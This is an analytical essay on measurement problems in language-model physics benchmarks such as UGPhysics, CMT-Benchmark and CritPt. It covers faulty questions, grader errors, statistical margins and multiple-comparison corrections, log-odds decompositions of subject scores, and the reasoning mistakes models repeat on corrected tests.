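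Even without that count, we can calculate limits on GPT-5.6-Sol's score on all 100 UGPhysics questions. The score would be 75.5% if the model failed every attempt at repaired versions of the 18 dropped questions, and 93.5% if every attempt succeeded. The original 83.0% is within this range, so we can't prove from the UGPhysics figures alone that the original score was too low.

Another test in the audit favors the upper part of the range. CMT-Benchmark has 50 expert-written questions about condensed matter. The reviewers repaired 29 faulty questions and dropped only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4 still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

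#### Faulty questions that nobody checked

The reviewers did not look at the 78 UGPhysics questions with accepted answers. Some of these may also be faulty, because a model can still give an accepted answer to a faulty question by guessing what the author meant or matching a wrong reference answer by chance.

The pass@4 scores are evidence of this. Before the audit, the grader accepted at least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's four answers on 88 of the 100 UGPhysics questions. Only 82 of the 100 questions passed the audit, so at least six of those 88 were faulty.

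CMT-Benchmark is more informative because the reviewers checked every question. They found 30 of the 50 faulty. GPT-5.6-Sol had accepted answers to 36 of the original questions, so at least 16 of those 36 were faulty. An audit of only the rejected answers could have missed these faulty questions.

The UGPhysics sample therefore contains at least 18 faulty questions. If the rate is the same across the benchmark, about 1,000 of its 5,520 problems are faulty. Because the sample is small, the number could be from about 650 to 1,470.

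The choice of questions to review also favored GPT-5.6-Sol, because the reviewers looked for faults only among questions it had failed. Other models could still be losing marks on faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right. On UGPhysics, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 3.5 points before the audit and trailed it by 1.2 points afterwards. This reversal is weak evidence that GPT-5.6-Sol is better at undergraduate physics.

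### How far the reviewers agreed

Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected answers and disagreed on 56 (29%). A third review settled each disagreement. The other 54 answers, including eight of the 22 from UGPhysics, had only one reviewer.

If the reviewers used the three labels in the same proportions as the final results, two of them would agree on 47% of the answers by chance. The observed agreement of 71% then gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46, which is only moderate.

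Most of the disagreements do not affect the main finding, though. In 34 of the 56, one reviewer chose benchmark error and the other chose grader error, so neither blamed the model. This was the case for 17 of the 19 disagreements on PRISM-Physics.

In the other 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if all 22 were model errors, the final count would rise only from 12 to 34 out of 250, or 14%. On UGPhysics, a reviewer blamed the model in only one disagreement, so at most two of the 22 rejections there could be model errors.

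These limits hold only if two reviewers who agreed were right. Both could have made the same mistake, particularly since the preliminary AI review might have influenced them. Ansari and colleagues do not report how often the reviewers disagreed with it. A stronger test would have some reviewers solve the question before seeing the AI's review or the model's response. On CMT-Benchmark, reviewers were instructed to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

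### How faulty questions can create a weak subject

Faults are probably spread unevenly across subjects, because exercise books differ in quality and some subjects rely more on diagrams or unstated conventions. They may therefore change the general shape of a model's profile rather than lower every subject score by a similar proportion.

Suppose a model answers 90% of sound questions correctly in two subjects. In one, 5% of the questions are so faulty that a good answer earns no mark, and in the other 30% are. If $a$ is the accuracy on sound questions and $f$ is the share of faulty ones, the measured score is

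$$\text{score} = a(1-f).$$

The model scores 85.5% in the first subject and 63.0% in the second, so it appears more than 22 points weaker in the second, although it is equally good at both. A weaker model that answers 40% of sound questions correctly would score 38% and 28%, a gap of only ten points. A false weakness therefore looks larger as models improve.

Testing more models would not reveal the mistake, because they would all lose marks on the same questions. Repeating the questions would not reveal it either.

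Geometrical optics is an obvious subject to check for faulty questions, since almost every strong model did badly on its 58 questions. Textbook questions on lenses and mirrors often depend on a diagram or a sign convention, and UGPhysics includes only problems without images. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 25.9% in geometrical optics and 46.0% on all the English questions. If 18% of questions were faulty overall, about 54% of those in geometrical optics would have to be faulty to explain the whole gap. That is a lot, so faults probably explain only part of it. The audit does not break down its 18 faulty questions by subject, and a random sample of 100 would include only about one question on geometrical optics, so it can't show how many of the 58 are faulty. Two physicists could check them all fairly quickly.

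Grader errors can distort skill scores in the same way. A formula can be written in many equivalent forms, so a grader is more likely to reject a correct formula than a correct "true" or "false". If derivation questions end in formulas more often than recall questions do, grader errors will make models look worse at derivation. The UGPhysics rules can also inflate scores on numerical answers, because they accept answers that are off by a power of ten. Separate scores for each answer type within each skill would show how large these distortions are, but *UGPhysics* does not report them.

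## Whether a gap between scores belongs to the model, the questions or chance

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B correctly answered 57.5% of the English semiconductor questions in UGPhysics, but only 25.9% of the English geometrical optics questions. The model may know semiconductors better than optics, but the gap could also come from chance in which questions the benchmark includes, a different mix of recall and derivation questions in each subject, or optics questions that are harder for every model. The tables in *UGPhysics* contain enough data to estimate roughly how much each of these contributes.

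### How far chance can move a score

The 58 geometrical optics questions are a small selection from all those that a textbook could ask about lenses and mirrors. Another 58 would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool and works out how much the score would vary from one draw to the next. The typical size of this variation is the standard error. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, it is

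$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time. For geometrical optics,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.259 \times 0.741}{58}} \approx 0.057,$$

so the margin is about ±11 points. Semiconductor physics has 186 questions and a margin of ±7. The margin for quantum mechanics, with 1,019 questions, is only ±3. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

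The formula becomes unreliable for small sets of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse with fewer questions. UGPhysics has only five cosmology questions, and if a model got all five right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty about the model's accuracy.

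Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a similar Bayesian one. With $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For five right answers out of five, this range is 57% to 100%. For geometrical optics, it is 16% to 38%, close to the 15% to 37% from the simpler formula. The simpler formula is therefore good enough for all 13 subjects, but not for the smallest topics within them.

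#### Questions that share a set-up

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, but UGPhysics includes questions split from the same multi-part problem. Three questions that share a set-up provide less information than three unrelated ones.

If questions come in groups of $m$ and the marks within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1.26, which would widen the margin for geometrical optics from ±11 to ±14 points. *UGPhysics* does not report how many questions share a set-up, so the true factor is unknown. Miller measured factors of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 on three other tests with grouped questions, the largest on a reading test with many questions on each passage.

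#### More attempts at the same questions

Averaging several attempts at each question, as mean@4 does, reduces the variation that comes from a model's changing answers, but not the variation from the choice of questions. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Four attempts at each question instead of one halve the variance of the score, and unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds.

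Turning off randomness, as Xu and colleagues did for most models, makes a score repeatable but no more precise. In the same example, a model without randomness always gets a question right if its chance of success with randomness was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance of the score is the same as for a single random attempt, but further attempts can't reduce it.

Comparing two models on the same questions also reduces the effect of chance, because an unusually hard question lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. When the marks of two equally good models have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions, where two models would normally need to differ by about 11 points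 for the gap to stand out from chance. Question-by-question comparison and averaging over many attempts reduce this to 2 to 4 points. Question-by-question comparison can't help with a gap between optics and semiconductor physics, since the two subjects have no questions in common.

### Seventy-eight gaps between 13 subjects

The standard error of a gap between two subjects combines the errors of both scores:

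$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}.$$

The gap between semiconductor physics and geometrical optics is 31.7 points, with a margin of ±13. If someone had chosen these two subjects in advance, chance alone would be a very unlikely explanation. But they are the best and worst of 13 subjects, and anyone who picks the widest gap in a table will find a wide one even if the model is equally good at every subject.

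Thirteen subjects make 78 pairs. If there were no real differences between subjects, about four of the 78 gaps would still look significant at the usual 95% standard. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correcting for the number of tests produced at least one false difference 19% of the time.

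The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 78 pairs, a gap must be at least about 3.4 times its standard error, instead of 1.96 times, to count as significant. The Holm correction is slightly more lenient because it tests the clearest gap first at the Bonferroni threshold, then relaxes the threshold a little each time a gap passes.

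For the DeepSeek model, 41 of the 78 gaps meet the uncorrected standard, and 11 remain significant after either correction. Nine of the 11 involve atomic or semiconductor physics. The other two, between geometrical optics and quantum mechanics and between geometrical optics and relativity, are borderline, and the result depends on which common formula one uses for the standard error. Mandujano Reyes found a similar pattern in real data. Of 15 gaps between six models on MMLU-Pro, five looked significant before correction and three remained so afterward, but one of those three narrowly failed under another reasonable method.

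A single test of all 13 subjects together avoids the problem of choosing pairs. It adds up how far each subject score $p_s$ lies from the total score $p$, relative to what chance would produce:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_s \frac{n_s\,(p_s - p)^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

If chance were the only cause, the overall test would give a result of about 12. It gives about 70, and chance would produce a result that large less than once in a billion times. If shared set-ups made every standard error 1.5 times larger, none of the 78 gaps would remain significant after the Bonferroni correction, but the overall test would still give a result that chance produces about once in 500 times. So the subject scores almost certainly differ for some reason other than chance, but it is much less certain which subjects differ.

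### What the skill mix predicts

A model's scores in two subjects can differ because the subjects contain different kinds of questions. Recall questions make up 23% of the atomic physics questions but only 5% of those in theoretical mechanics, where 70% are derivations. The DeepSeek model is much better at recall than at derivation, so it should do better in atomic physics even if it knows both subjects equally well.

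To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that the model's accuracy depends only on the skill label. Its expected score in a subject is then the average of its skill scores, weighted by the subject's skill mix:

$$\text{expected score}_s = \sum_k w_{sk}\,a_k,$$

where $w_{sk}$ is the share of subject $s$ with skill label $k$ and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on that skill. For atomic physics, with the skills in the order recall, law application, derivation, practical application and "others",

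$$0.231(64.4) + 0.428(49.4) + 0.154(38.6) + 0.154(43.0) + 0.033(48.5) \approx 50.2\%.$$

For theoretical mechanics, the same calculation gives an expected score of 42.3%. The actual scores are 15.4 points apart and the expected scores are 7.9 points apart, so the skill mix accounts for about half of the gap.

The table gives the results for all 13 subjects in English. The margin is the 95% margin from chance, assuming independent questions.

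| Subject | Score (%) | Margin | Expected from skill mix (%) | Score minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor physics | 57.5 | ±7.1 | 48.2 | +9.4 |
| Atomic physics | 53.7 | ±3.2 | 50.2 | +3.5 |
| Relativity | 50.2 | ±6.8 | 45.0 | +5.2 |
| Quantum mechanics | 46.7 | ±3.1 | 45.1 | +1.6 |
| Wave optics | 46.7 | ±5.6 | 46.6 | +0.1 |
| Classical electromagnetism | 46.4 | ±4.9 | 45.8 | +0.6 |
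| Thermodynamics | 45.7 | ±5.1 | 46.1 | −0.4 |
| Classical mechanics | 44.3 | ±3.4 | 44.3 | −0.1 |
| Solid-state physics | 40.7 | ±7.3 | 44.7 | −4.0 |
| Statistical mechanics | 40.4 | ±4.1 | 44.9 | −4.6 |
| Theoretical mechanics | 38.2 | ±5.3 | 42.3 | −4.0 |
| Electrodynamics | 34.8 | ±6.9 | 45.3 | −10.5 |
| Geometrical optics | 25.9 | ±11.3 | 46.3 | −20.5 |

The skill mix explains some of the variation in scores, but not most of it. The $\chi^2$ statistic falls from 70 to about 40 when the actual scores are compared with those expected from the skill mix instead of with the overall average, but that is still far above what chance would give. The expected scores are all between 42% and 50%, while the actual scores range from 26% to 58%.

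Geometrical optics has an ordinary mix of questions: four on recall, 24 on law application, 13 derivations, 15 practical problems and two others. With that mix, the model would be expected to answer about 27 of the 58 correctly, but it answered 15. No mix of skills could explain such a low score, because the model would be expected to get about 22 right even if all 58 questions were derivations, its weakest skill. Its electrodynamics score is also below its derivation score. After a correction for testing 13 subjects, only geometrical optics and, narrowly, electrodynamics still differ clearly from their expected scores.

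The calculation probably overstates how much the skill mix explains the score in atomic physics. More than a third of all recall questions are about atomic physics. If those questions are easy for reasons unrelated to recall, they raise the model's recall score, which then raises the expected score for atomic physics. The earlier calculation, in which subject differences explained about four points of the gap between recall and derivation, has the reverse problem, because each subject's score partly reflects the skills its questions test. Separating the effects of subject and skill would take question-by-question results and a statistical model that estimates both together.

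### Why percentage gaps are hard to compare

Gaps in percentage points also depend on how strong a model is. DeepSeek-MOE-16B-Chat, one of the weakest models tested in *UGPhysics*, scored 13.2% on recall and 3.1% on derivation, a gap of 10 points. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 69.2% and 42.2%, a gap of 27 points. The larger gap doesn't show that derivation is a bigger problem for o1-mini, because the DeepSeek model's derivation score could be at most 13.2 points below its recall score.

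Log-odds avoid this limit. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An accuracy of 50% corresponds to 0, 73% to about 1, and 27% to about −1. There is no upper or lower limit, so a step from 89% to 99% counts for much more than a step from 50% to 60%. (In the first case the errors fall by more than nine tenths, and in the second by a fifth.)

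| Model | Recall | Derivation | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MOE-16B-Chat | 13.2% | 3.1% | 10.1 | 1.57 |
| o1-mini | 69.2% | 42.2% | 27.0 | 1.12 |

On this scale, the weak model has the larger gap. Its ratio of right to wrong answers is 4.8 times as high on recall as on derivation, compared with 3.1 times for o1-mini. The difference between the two gaps is a little over twice its standard error, so it may be partly due to chance. Derivation seems to become a bigger relative problem as models improve when scores are compared as percentages, but there is no sign of this in the ratios.

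A few lucky guesses change log-odds a lot when scores are low, and the weak model got only 68 of 2,220 derivations right. If recall questions include more true/false items than derivations do, guessing will have raised the model's recall score and widened the gap.

### Separating the subject from the model

Log-odds also make it possible to split a subject score into parts. For model $m$ and subject $s$,

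$$\ln\frac{p_{ms}}{1-p_{ms}} = \theta_m - b_s + \gamma_{ms}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general ability and $b_s$ is the difficulty of the subject's questions, which is the same for every model. The remainder, $\gamma_{ms}$, is positive if the model does better in the subject than these two terms predict and negative if it does worse. Only this term describes a strength or weakness particular to that model. Mandujano Reyes similarly splits the marks on individual questions into an effect of the model, an effect of the question and a remainder.

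The published tables are enough for a rough estimate. The DeepSeek model's total of 46.0% corresponds to log-odds of −0.16, and its geometrical optics score to −1.05, which is 0.89 lower. The next step is to repeat this subtraction for five other strong open models: Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, QwQ-32B-Preview and LLaMA3.3-70B. The average difference across all six models is the shift they share, and the rest of the DeepSeek model's difference is specific to that model.

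| Subject | Shift shared by six models | DeepSeek model's own term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor physics | +0.34 | +0.13 | 0.15 |
| Atomic physics | +0.26 | +0.05 | 0.07 |
| Relativity | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.14 |
| Theoretical mechanics | −0.20 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Electrodynamics | −0.33 | −0.14 | 0.15 |
| Geometrical optics | −0.76 | −0.13 | 0.30 |

Most of the DeepSeek model's profile is shared with the other models. The terms specific to it are all about as large as their standard errors or smaller, so none of them is good evidence of a strength or weakness. The standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because they ignore that the models answered the same questions. With the shared shift alone, the model would have answered 16 or 17 of the geometrical optics questions correctly, close to its actual 15.

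A shared shift suggests, but doesn't prove, that the questions are the cause. Language models learn from similar text, so they may all be bad at picturing the path of a ray through a lens, and the equation would count that shared weakness as difficulty. If physics students found these 58 questions no harder than the rest, the weakness would belong to the models. For now, the questions are the more likely cause, because optics was one of the DeepSeek model's best fields on the PHYSICS test. Faulty questions may partly explain the shift.

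The same argument weakens the earlier evidence that reasoning training helped more in relativity than in thermodynamics. The DeepSeek model's lead over LLaMA3.3-70B is 14 points larger in relativity, with a margin of ±12. But these two leads are close to the largest and smallest among 13 subjects, so a difference this large is not very surprising.

### The same questions in two languages

A gap between scores on the English and Chinese versions of UGPhysics is easier to interpret, because both versions test the same mix of skills and the physics is equally difficult.

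| Model | English | Chinese | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 35.9% | 26.1% | −9.8 | −0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.0% | 36.5% | +0.5 | +0.02 |

Each change has a margin of less than ±2 points, so chance can't explain the Llama model's drop. The Qwen model did equally well on the Chinese questions, so they are not harder in general. The cause is therefore specific to the Llama model. It concerns language rather than physics, because the model solved many more of the same problems in English.

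Xu and colleagues suggest that the difference between these two models comes from the amount of Chinese in the training text. That probably explains this difference, but not every case. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 36.1% in English and 27.8% in Chinese. The 7B version scored nine points lower in Chinese than in English. The further training seems to have weakened these models' performance in Chinese, or at least improved it less than in English.

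The comparison is less clear within a single subject. Like QwQ-32B-Preview, two other models did much worse on wave optics in Chinese: LLaMA3.3-70B lost 16 points and GPT-4o lost 12. But Qwen2.5-72B lost only two, so if the cause is the Chinese wording or its marking, it does not affect all models.

#### A strength that disappears in Chinese

In English, LLaMA3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B have almost the same total score, so any gap between them in one subject is a difference in how their scores are spread across subjects. There appears to be such a gap in mechanics. Across classical mechanics, theoretical mechanics and relativity, the Qwen model answered 516 of 1,362 questions correctly and the Llama model 430. This lead of 6.3 percentage points (±3.6) looks like a real strength, although someone who groups subjects after seeing the scores can often find a lead like this.

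On the Chinese questions, the Qwen model leads by 10.4 points overall but by only 8.6 points in the three subjects, where its lead is also slightly smaller than average in log-odds. A special strength in mechanics should have given it a larger lead in those subjects. Since a real advantage in the physics should have appeared in both languages, the English result either was largely luck or came from how the Qwen model handles mechanics questions in English.

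### When a subject score adds anything to the total

Exam designers have a formal test for whether to report a subscore, the score for one part of an exam. Haberman (2008) proposed it in *When Can Subscores Have Value?* A candidate's true subscore is the average they would get over endless versions of that part. It can be estimated from the subscore they actually get or predicted from their total score. The total score is based on more questions than the subscore, but most of them are on other subjects. The subscore is worth reporting only if it estimates the true subscore more accurately than the total score does.

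The measure of quality is the proportional reduction in mean squared error,

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the estimate}}{\text{variance of the true subscores}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one that gives every candidate the average. For the subscore itself, this equals its reliability, the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences between candidates. For the total, it is roughly $\rho^2 r$, where $r$ is the reliability of the total and $\rho$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), a teaching module on educational measurement, divides the first figure by the second and calls the result the value-added ratio. A subscore adds value if the ratio is above 1.

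Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total score has a reliability of 0.95. If the true subscore and true total correlate at 0.9, the total explains $0.81 \times 0.95 = 0.77$ of the variance in the true subscore. The subscore explains only 0.70, so the total is the better predictor. If the correlation is 0.8, the total explains only 0.61 and the subscore is worth reporting. A subscore therefore needs enough questions and must measure something different enough from the rest of the exam. Some exams report subscores that fail this test. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to check whether a subscore could have passed by chance.

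#### A rough test on UGPhysics

A full calculation needs question-by-question results, but the Chinese and English scores are enough for a rough one. It treats the 31 models as the candidates and their Chinese score in a subject as a second measurement of the same ability. It then compares how well that Chinese score correlates with the English score in the same subject and with the English total.

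| Chinese score to predict | Correlation with English score in the same subject | Correlation with English total |
|---|---|---|
| Geometrical optics (58 questions) | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Atomic physics (915 questions) | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A model's total score in English predicts its geometrical optics score in Chinese better than its geometrical optics score in English does, even though the 58 optics problems are the same in both languages. In atomic physics, which has many more questions, the English total and the English subject score predict the Chinese subject score about equally well.

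This result depends on which models are in the group. Their English totals range from 5% to 50%, a spread so wide that general ability is bound to dominate the result. Among models with similar totals, a score based on hundreds of questions might add information beyond the total. The models also differ in how well they read Chinese, which adds noise to both correlations.

### One general ability or several

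Among the 31 models, those that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, much as people have in a century of intelligence tests. Researchers study this pattern by looking for a single factor, a weighted combination of all the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible.

One factor usually accounts for most of the variation in language models' scores across benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% on a different set of benchmarks, and found up to three factors stronger than random data would produce. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor, plus some extra correlation between two knowledge-heavy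 tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

A single factor may explain less of the variation in scores among newer models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. That would fit the idea that newer models are more specialized, but the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges.

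Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. The English results on UGPhysics fit this, with Qwen2.5-Math-72B beating the 7B version by 9 to 21 points in all 13 subjects. A strong general factor therefore need not be a single ability. A sample that mixes small and large models will show one even if models of the same size have quite different strengths.

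These findings are compatible with *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which measured how evenly models perform across the parts of 19 benchmarks and found that some totals hide large differences. The two kinds of study measure different things. If every model does badly in geometrical optics, each has an uneven profile, yet one factor can still explain all the differences between models. In the equation above, uneven performance can come from either $b_s$ or $\gamma_{ms}$, but only $\gamma_{ms}$ is evidence against a single factor.

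#### Subject labels on two large tests

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) tested whether subject labels mark out separate abilities. It analyzed the results of 29 language models on 428 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has eight subject areas, including physics. If the areas tested different abilities, questions from the same area would show similar patterns in which models got them right or wrong. The labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns.

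To interpret that figure, the researchers simulated models with only one ability. In the simulated data, the labels explained 3.1% on average by chance, and more than 4.2% in fewer than one case in 20. The real result is therefore what one would expect if the eight areas all tested the same thing. Further simulations showed that the method would have detected clearly distinct abilities but could have missed small differences. However, the ranking of the models varied slightly more between areas than a single ability would predict.

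With more data, small differences do appear. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used the results of 1,000 open models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, an older multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. It estimated each model's ability in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and its ability in everything else. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, very high but clearly below 1, and a statistical model with both abilities predicted unseen results better than one with a single ability.

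Even with a correlation that high, the remaining differences can matter to someone choosing between similar models. Paquin and Jain found that 11 of the 50 models that did best on the science and mathematics questions were not among the 50 with the best MMLU totals. Both studies compare broad fields, though, and neither tests whether optics and mechanics are separate abilities. Two branches of physics probably have more in common than physics and law, so telling them apart might take even more data.

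## What frontier and open models still get wrong on corrected tests

Three leading models scored 88% to 92% on the UGPhysics questions that remained after the 2026 audit, which leaves few mistakes to compare across subjects or skills. Ansari and colleagues also corrected three harder tests, for which physicists wrote original questions. Scores on these tests are lower and further apart.

### Scores on three expert-written tests

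The three tests are HLE-Physics, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. CritPt's problems come from most areas of current physics research. The table gives each model's corrected mean@4 and then its pass@4, both as percentages. The last three models are open.

| Model | HLE-Physics (116 questions) | CMT-Benchmark (49) | CritPt (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.7 / 91.4 | 87.2 / 98.0 | 87.5 / 94.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 85.2 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 90.7 |
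| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9 / 74.1 | 78.1 / 87.8 | 54.6 / 68.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.8 / 82.8 | 84.2 / 93.9 | 66.7 / 81.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 / 78.4 | 60.7 / 77.6 | 40.3 / 63.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.8 / 60.3 | 54.6 / 73.5 | 28.2 / 44.4 |

Kimi K3's mean@4 score is 3 points below GPT-5.6-Sol's on CMT-Benchmark, 6 points below on HLE-Physics and 21 points below on CritPt. With so few questions, the first two gaps could easily be due to chance. The third is larger than its margin of error, which is at most 15 points. Kimi K3 also beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, on all three tests. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, trails GPT-5.6-Sol by 33 to 59 points.

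GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash could use tools, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B could not. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 also ran at their maximum reasoning effort. Some of the gaps between the models' scores may therefore come from these different test conditions. All six models predate the audit, and newer ones may do better.

#### Why the CritPt score more than doubled

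Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's published CritPt score was 32.3%, which the testing company Artificial Analysis measured on all 70 challenges. The official answers are secret, so the audit's reviewers worked out their own answers for 56 challenges. They repaired 19 and dropped two.

One of the repaired challenges asks for the lowest energy of a set of interacting spins but doesn't specify whether each spin is a Pauli matrix $\sigma$ or the operator $S = \sigma/2$. The energy depends on products of two spins, so the two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four.

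Such repairs explain little of the rise, however. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges in their original wording. Even if it had scored zero on the other 14, its score on all 70 would have been 66%, twice the published figure. So either the official marking rejects many correct answers, access to tools helped a great deal, or the reviewers' answers are often wrong. Each challenge had only one reviewer, who could use AI, so a reviewer and a model might sometimes make the same mistake.

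A separate correction is evidence that widespread reviewer mistakes are less likely. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and its newer model Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts at each challenge. Ansari and colleagues take this figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and warn against a direct comparison, because the model, the questions and the judge all differ.

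### Solving a question once and solving it every time

The ratio of mean@4 to pass@4 is a useful measure of reliability. It gives the share of correct attempts on the questions that a model solved at least once:

$$\frac{\text{mean@4}}{\text{pass@4}} = \frac{\text{correct attempts}}{4 \times \text{questions solved at least once}}.$$

On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 106 of the 116 questions at least once. It made 424 attempts at those 106 questions and got 365 right, or 86%. A single attempt at one of these questions therefore had about a one-in-seven chance of being wrong, even though the model could solve the problem.

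GLM-5.3-Flash solved 91 HLE-Physics questions at least once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86. But GLM-5.3-Flash got only 65% of its attempts at those questions right, compared with 88% for Gemini. GLM-5.3-Flash is therefore the better choice only for someone who can check several answers to each question.

Inconsistency also accounts for part of Kimi K3's gap with GPT-5.6-Sol on CritPt. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 51 of the 54 challenges at least once and Kimi K3 solved 44, a gap of 13 percentage points. The gap in mean@4 is wider, at 21 points, because on the challenges each model solved at least once, 82% of Kimi K3's attempts were correct, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6-Sol's.

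Pass@4 can overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Some HLE-Physics questions are multiple choice, and a model guessing at random among five options would be right at least once in four attempts 59% of the time.

### Three recurring mistakes

Across all six corrected tests, GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of 462 questions. Nineteen of the 45 are from HLE-Physics. Ansari and colleagues read all 45 and describe three recurring mistakes.

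#### Answering a related question

One HLE-Physics question is about vacuum diagrams, which represent particle interactions with nothing coming in or going out. Each diagram has a symmetry factor, the number of ways to rearrange its parts without changing it. The question asks for the sum of three such factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol found the correct factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. But it then reported

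$$\frac{1}{48} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{128} \approx 0.09.$$

Physicists divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so sums of reciprocals are common in real calculations. This may be why the model gave the sum of reciprocals.

The model made a similar mistake on a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits. In all four attempts, it used a wavelength that the question explicitly rules out. Its expression was otherwise equivalent to the reference answer.

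#### Overlooking allowed cases

One CMT-Benchmark question is about a material in which electrons hop between sites at a rate set by a parameter $t$. The model accepted the claim that the system is superconducting. But the question allows $t = 0$, in which case the electrons can't hop. They can still form pairs, but the pairs can't move and so carry no current.

On a CritPt challenge about particles that interact through light, the model left out the complex phase of the numbers that describe how each particle responds. In one attempt, it stated that these numbers were real. That assumption removes terms that can reverse the sign of the predicted interaction.

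#### Using a valid result outside its scope

Another HLE-Physics question concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. While all the fragments are in the air, their center of mass follows the path the intact projectile would have taken. GPT-5.6-Sol applied this rule to the landing points, which is wrong if the fragments land at different times.

For example, suppose a projectile is 20 m above the ground and moving horizontally at 10 m/s when it splits into equal halves, one thrown upward at 15 m/s and the other downward at 15 m/s. Taking $g = 10\ \text{m/s}^2$, the lower half lands after 1 second, 10 m away, and the upper half after 4 seconds, 40 m away. The midpoint of the landing places is 25 m away, 5 m farther than the 20 m the intact projectile would have travelled.

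On a mathematical physics question, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related quantity. The sign is correct in the paper but doesn't belong in the answer.

#### Why subject and skill scores miss these mistakes

These six examples come from particle physics, optics, condensed matter, light scattering, mechanics and mathematical physics. They would also fall under several UGPhysics skill labels. For example, the double-slit question would probably count as law application and the CritPt challenge as derivation. A model with any of these habits would lose a few marks in many categories, so its scores by subject and skill would show no obvious weak spot.

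The examples resemble each other more than they resemble other questions in their subjects. In most of them, the model had the necessary physics but did not check its answer against the wording of the question or the conditions under which a rule applies. Ansari and colleagues do not report how many of the 45 questions fit each description, and some of the questions may have undetected faults.

### Deriving results from recent papers

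The tests discussed so far require a short final answer. Several benchmarks from 2026 have longer tasks, but Ansari and colleagues did not audit any of them, so faulty questions or marking may explain some of the failures below.

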